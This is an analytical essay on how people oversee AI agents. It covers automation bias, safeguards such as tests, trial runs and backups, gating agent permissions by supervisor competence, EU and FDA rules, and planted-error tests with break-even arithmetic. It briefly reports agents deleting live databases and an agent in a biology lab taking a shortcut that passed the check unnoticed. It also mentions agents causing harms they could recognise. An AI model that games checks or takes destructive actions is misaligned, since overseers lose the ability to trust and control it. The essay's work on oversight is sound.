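Some interfaces make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Others explain why the AI might be wrong. In one-off decisions, forcing people to think first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to *AI Watchdog*. But three designs that force people to think first failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking. The designs that reduce over-reliance most also tend to be the most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In the dermatology experiments, answering before seeing the AI's answer made little difference to final accuracy.

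A first guess protects people only if it is informed. In the child fracture study, de Vries and colleagues compared a system that recommended one diagnosis and treatment with one that let users test their own ideas. When the system was wrong, medical students seemed to do worse testing their own ideas than receiving a recommendation, while physicians did not. The difference wasn't significant, but people who can't come up with a good hypothesis plausibly gain little from testing their own.

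For novices, a question about their goal may work better than a question about the solution. The Tastemaker writer couldn't have predicted what secure login code looks like, but she could have answered "Who should be able to connect?" An automated test could then have tried to connect as a stranger.

### Checks that don't depend on the user's knowledge

Some safeguards work even if the supervisor can't judge the agent's output. Tests and reviewers can detect errors, while backups and spending limits mainly reduce the harm from undetected errors.

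| Safeguard | Errors it can catch or limit | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results that break a stated rule | A wrong or missing rule |
| Preview or trial run | A surprising scale or target, such as 3,000 deletions instead of 30 | Wrong values that look normal |
| Undo | Reversible mistakes that someone notices in time | Leaks, sent messages and unnoticed mistakes |
| Separate backup | Deleted or corrupted data | Leaks, and damage that later backups copy |
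| Spending limit | Large or repeated purchases | Small purchases of the wrong thing |
| Second reviewer | Errors the first reviewer overlooked | Errors that both reviewers are prone to |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents work with drafts, trial runs and recycle bins whenever they can. Experts often set up similar protections themselves. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. Novices may not know these tools exist, so safe defaults should help novices more.

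These safeguards must be out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS's backups were not. Even then, undo can't help once someone has read an email the agent sent. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies how agents could clean up after their own mistakes, such as sending spam, but by then they can only reduce the harm.

#### Tests written by the agent

If an agent misunderstands the goal, its own test of the work will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose a company gives customers 30 days to pay and asks an agent to send reminders to anyone more than 30 days late. The agent counts from the invoice date instead of the due date, then tests that every invoice on its list is more than 30 days old. The test passes, and customers who are one day late get a reminder saying they are a month late.

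Experts, like novices, risk relying too much on passing tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes earlier research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Someone who knows the goal could provide a better test, such as checking that an invoice issued 40 days ago does not trigger a reminder. Writing that example takes some knowledge of the business but no programming knowledge.

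A second AI reviewer can also help, even if it is the same model. In *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, models flagged most of the harms they went on to cause when researchers asked them about the same pages separately. The models could identify these harms but didn't use that ability while acting. A reviewer with the same misleading instructions could still repeat the agent's mistake, and the AI grader in Ma's experiment sometimes overlooked label leakage. In the invoice example, the reviewer would need to see the company's payment terms as well as the agent's description of its work.

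### One task, two displays

Suppose the agent has prepared 112 reminders, but only 40 of the invoices are more than 30 days late. The overseer could be an office manager new to bookkeeping or an experienced accountant.

The manager's display should start with the effect: "112 customers will receive an email saying that they are more than 30 days late. Last month, 38 did." Below that, it should show a few of the least overdue invoices, with dates taken directly from the accounting system:

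- **Issued:** October 20
- **Due:** November 19
- **Today:** December 5
- **Days late:** 16

The manager can see that 16 is less than 30 without knowing how the agent selected the invoices. The options should include asking the accountant, since a manager who notices something odd may not know how to fix it.

The accountant should first enter a rough estimate of how many reminders to expect. If the estimate is 40, then 112 reminders would look suspicious before the agent's explanation could make the number seem reasonable. The display should then show the exact selection rule, the agent's assumptions and a total to compare with the ledger. It should also list unusual cases, such as customers whose payments have arrived but aren't yet matched to an invoice. The accountant can open any of these records and correct the rule.

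In both cases, the agent should save the emails as drafts and send the first ten as a trial batch. If the overseer misses the mistake, a confused customer may reply before the other 102 go out.

No experiment has tested this pair of displays. The manager's version could slow the accountant down because it shows three sample invoices instead of the full list. The accountant's version would probably be worse for the manager, who might see a precise rule and a matching total and conclude that someone had already checked the work.

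## Should an agent's permissions depend on who supervises it?

A company could show the office manager the 112 reminders more clearly. It could also require the accountant's approval before the manager sends them, which is a form of gating. Limits like this probably work best when they depend mainly on what the agent is about to do, and on the supervisor's competence only in a fairly narrow range of borderline cases.

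### Three kinds of gating

- **By person.** Someone gets access after showing a license, passing a test or building up a good record.
- **By action.** No agent can delete a live database or make a large payment without an extra step, whoever is supervising it.
- **By pairing.** Particular people can approve particular actions. An accountant can approve payments but not prescriptions, and a physician can do the reverse.

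Pairing fits the evidence on expertise best, because people are experts only relative to a task.

Coding agents already have a loose version of gating by track record, but users set the agent's permissions themselves. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically, without first having to show that they can catch the agent's mistakes.

All of these gates are meant to prevent accidents. Preventing deliberate misuse takes different checks. A developer that offers a model that is good at hacking only to vetted security teams, for example, has to find out who the applicants are and what they want the model for, because a skilled criminal could pass a test of competence. Those background checks wouldn't replace the competence test, since an honest beginner could pass them. Expertise should also make accidents less likely, but it makes a malicious user more dangerous.

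### Rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require competent overseers, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that sift job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority," and must support them. The article doesn't mention a license, test or minimum score, so each organization has to work out what competence is necessary.

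Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must also design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight task knew their monitor could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

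Article 14 also bars an organization from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, sets start dates of December 2, 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

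A broader duty on AI literacy already applies, but the same amendments weakened it. Organizations used to have to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had a "sufficient level" of literacy. Now they have to support the development of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In any case, AI literacy is mostly knowledge about AI, so an accountant and a designer could be equally AI-literate and still differ greatly in how well they check a ledger.

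The act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties of deployers (the people and organizations that use an AI system). Most uses of ordinary coding and email agents probably don't count as high-risk under the act. The competence rule will therefore not cover many of the people who know least about the work they delegate.

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules requiring human involvement in some automated decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025).

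### Rules for medical software in the US

Having a person check an AI system's output doesn't take the system out of the EU's high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission as confirming that human involvement "has no effect on the classification." But in the US, having a capable human reviewer can exclude some medical software from regulation as a device.

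The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in guidance reissued on January 29, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). By law, software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions. The FDA takes this to exclude software meant to replace or direct their judgment.
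- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently.

The FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. This classification doesn't ban it, and the agency chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software.

A professional supervisor also needs time to check. The FDA notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems for a clinician to consider, but it would oversee the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. An agent that ordered a drug by itself would presumably be a device too, whoever supervised it, because it would replace the clinician's judgment.

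These criteria give developers a reason to offer some medical AI only to clinicians. However, the criteria depend on the intended user and don't themselves require a company to check anyone's license. They also treat all health care professionals alike, though a primary care physician and a dermatologist may differ greatly in how many wrong skin diagnoses they would notice.

The FDA is considering tying oversight more directly to expertise. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper suggests that functions for patients may need tighter controls because people with limited expertise may not recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*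 (2026).

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Comments closed on October 19. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper proposes no change in policy.

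### The case for gating by competence

Supervisors differ in how many errors they catch, and the errors they miss can hurt people who never chose to use an agent. A company can change a supervisor's permissions in minutes, while training that person to check better may take months. In the delegation model, bonuses did little to stop weak checkers from handing over work unchecked. Taking away their permission to hand over that work would have solved the employer's problem directly.

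But a competence test would probably not have prevented most of the five accidents described earlier. Amazon's engineers and Summer Yue would presumably have passed any reasonable test, and the founders of PocketOS and SaaStr might have too. If software that the agent couldn't bypass had required separate confirmation before deleting live data, it would have stopped or at least delayed all four deletions. A test of database knowledge seems most likely to have helped at Moltbook, if its founder had failed it. These cases can't show how much competence matters in general, but they show that agents need limits even when competent people supervise them.

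Setting an agent's permissions by its supervisor's competence can also backfire if experts' agents get much wider permissions, because each error the experts miss can then do more damage. A company should widen these permissions only if the extra work the agents can do is worth more than the extra harm.

#### Objections

Novices often gain the most from AI. The residents in the aneurysm study found more aneurysms with the software, so barring them from using it could harm patients. The best response is to let novices use an agent to draft, analyze or practice on a copy of the data, and require someone else only for the final, irreversible step. This preserves most of the benefit when the novice needs only a draft, but less when the value depends on the last step, as it did for the Tastemaker writer, whose connector was useful only once it was live. In her case, an hour of an engineer's time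 might have replaced the expertise she lacked.

Credentials and experience poorly predict how well someone checks an agent's work. If a company based an agent's permissions on its supervisor's job title or years of practice, many weak checkers would qualify to supervise agents with broad permissions. The company can avoid this by testing how well supervisors check. They would have to retake the test from time to time, because skills fade and agents change.

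People can also lie about their qualifications or switch to an agent that doesn't ask about them. Makers of consumer apps can't do much about this, and strict requirements might push novices toward tools with fewer safeguards. An employer can do more because it controls the systems that agents act on. If the payment system accepts only transfers that an accountant has approved, it doesn't matter which agent prepared them or what its user claimed. PocketOS's database had no such protection.

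The hardest objection to answer is that people denied an agent's help may not get an expert's help instead. The FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription AI therapist for people with depression who didn't want traditional therapy. According to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*, they were hesitant to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight. Under that condition, someone who refuses to see a clinician could get no treatment.

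Whether to gate an agent's permissions by its supervisor's expertise should depend partly on who bears the risk. An adult who risks only their own files can reasonably choose an agent they can't check over no help at all. But when a small business leaks its customers' data, the fact that it couldn't afford an engineer doesn't reduce the harm to them. Gating is therefore easiest to justify for actions that can hurt third parties. The depressed patient is a harder case, because the patient bears both the risk of a bad therapist and the risk of having none.

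### What a competent overseer still needs

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, followed biologists and computer scientists as they tested coding agents on ordinary tasks in a computational biology laboratory. Even these specialists found some of the agents' failures hard to spot.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the scientists initially thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

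Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher could check the labels quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the plot don't, something has gone wrong. This check takes an expert seconds, but someone who doesn't know how flies walk can't use it. It also misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run and produce a plausible plot.

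Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- **Observation** of its steps and assumptions as well as its output
- **Control** over its tools, data and permitted actions
- **Intervention** in time to stop or repair a failure

Intervention depends on the other three, yet Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed mostly emphasized intervention, and sometimes control. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the OpenClaw accident, by contrast, Yue knew when to stop the agent but had no quick way to do it.

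They also argue that human review alone can't make agents safe, partly because there is too much to review. In a study they describe, five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. More reliable agents don't solve this problem, because people become complacent when failures are rare.

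Passi and Singh therefore want builders and deployers to share the work of oversight. Builders should make it easy to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it. Deployers should decide in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its access, give those people time and training, and secure the right to inspect its records after a failure.

The study is qualitative, so it shows how failures can go unnoticed but not how often they do. It doesn't test whether the recommendations reduce errors. It also doesn't compare experts with novices, although Passi and Singh suggest that novices may need simple summaries and automated alerts, while experts doing high-stakes work need detailed records.

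### Testing supervisors with planted errors

A license is at best evidence of knowledge. To find out how well its staff oversee an agent, a company could plant errors in the agent's work and count how many they miss. The staff should have their usual display, time and power to stop the agent. The test should also include correct work, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything, and a few answers that are right only by luck.

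The company can then compare the agent's error rate with a break-even rate for each group of staff and each permission. Suppose each task the agent gets right saves B dollars. If staff miss a share *m* of its errors and each missed error costs C dollars, the permission is worth granting when the agent's error rate is below:

B/(B + mC)

This is the earlier break-even formula, with B as the gain when the AI is right and mC as the expected loss when it is wrong. It assumes that errors cause no loss if someone catches them and that staff would make no errors doing the task by hand.

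In a hypothetical company, an agent handles payments to suppliers, and each correct task saves $5 of staff time. Office staff with no accounting background miss 60 percent of planted errors, and accountants miss 20 percent. If the agent can pay invoices and each missed error costs $500, the savings under office staff equal the losses when the agent gets 5/(5 + 0.6 × 500), or 1.6 percent, of its tasks wrong.

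| Permission | Cost of a missed error | Break-even rate, office staff | Break-even rate, accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft payments | $20 | 29% | 56% |
| Pay invoices | $500 | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $20,000 | 0.04% | 0.12% |

The cost of a missed error should include losses to suppliers and customers. Otherwise the company will grant permissions too freely.

The right rule changes as the agent improves:

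| Agent's error rate | Who can let it draft payments | Who can let it pay invoices | Who can let it change bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| 3% | Everyone | Accountants | Nobody |
| 1% | Everyone | Everyone | Nobody |
| 0.1% | Everyone | Everyone | Accountants |

The old agent errs on 3 percent of invoices, and the company gains $1,850 per 1,000 invoices if accountants supervise it but loses $4,150 if office staff do. The new agent errs on 1 percent, and the company gains $3,950 with accountants and $1,950 with office staff. A rule that kept office staff from using the agent to pay invoices made sense with the old agent but would waste money with the new one.

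Who supervises the agent matters only when the agent's error rate is between the break-even rates for accountants and office staff. For costly errors, the accountants' rate is about three times the office staff's, because accountants miss a third as many errors. The cost of an error varies by a factor of 1,000 across the three permissions, so what the agent is allowed to do matters more than who supervises it. This conclusion depends on the invented numbers. If accountants missed only 1 percent of errors, their break-even rate for changing bank details would be about 60 times the office staff's.

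The gap also disappears if novices gain enough from each correct action. Suppose office staff save $15 on each correct invoice because they would otherwise wait for an accountant. Their break-even rate for paying invoices is then 4.8 percent, the same as the accountants', so there is no reason to treat the two groups differently.

Tests like this can overstate how many errors supervisors catch. People expect errors in a test and look for them, but they may stop looking when errors are rare. If accountants missed 60 percent of errors in their daily work, their break-even rate for paying invoices would fall from 4.8 to 1.6 percent. The company could check for this by occasionally planting an error in ordinary work and blocking it before it took effect.

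Small tests are also imprecise. If accountants missed 10 of 50 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 11 to 33 percent, so their break-even rate for paying invoices could be from 2.9 to 8.2 percent. An agent that errs 3 percent of the time would fall just inside that range, so the test wouldn't settle whether it should be allowed to pay invoices. For one person who misses two errors out of ten, the interval runs from about 6 to 51 percent, so a short test can't reliably rank individual employees.

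For the most dangerous permissions, the agent's own error rate is the harder thing to measure. Before letting accountants use the agent to change bank details, the company would need to see it make about 2,400 changes in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.12 percent. Few companies change bank details that many times. It would be easier to reduce the cost of errors, for example by automatically notifying the supplier at its old address and holding payments to the new account for a few days. If that cut the cost of a missed error from $20,000 to $500, the break-even rates would be the same as for paying invoices.
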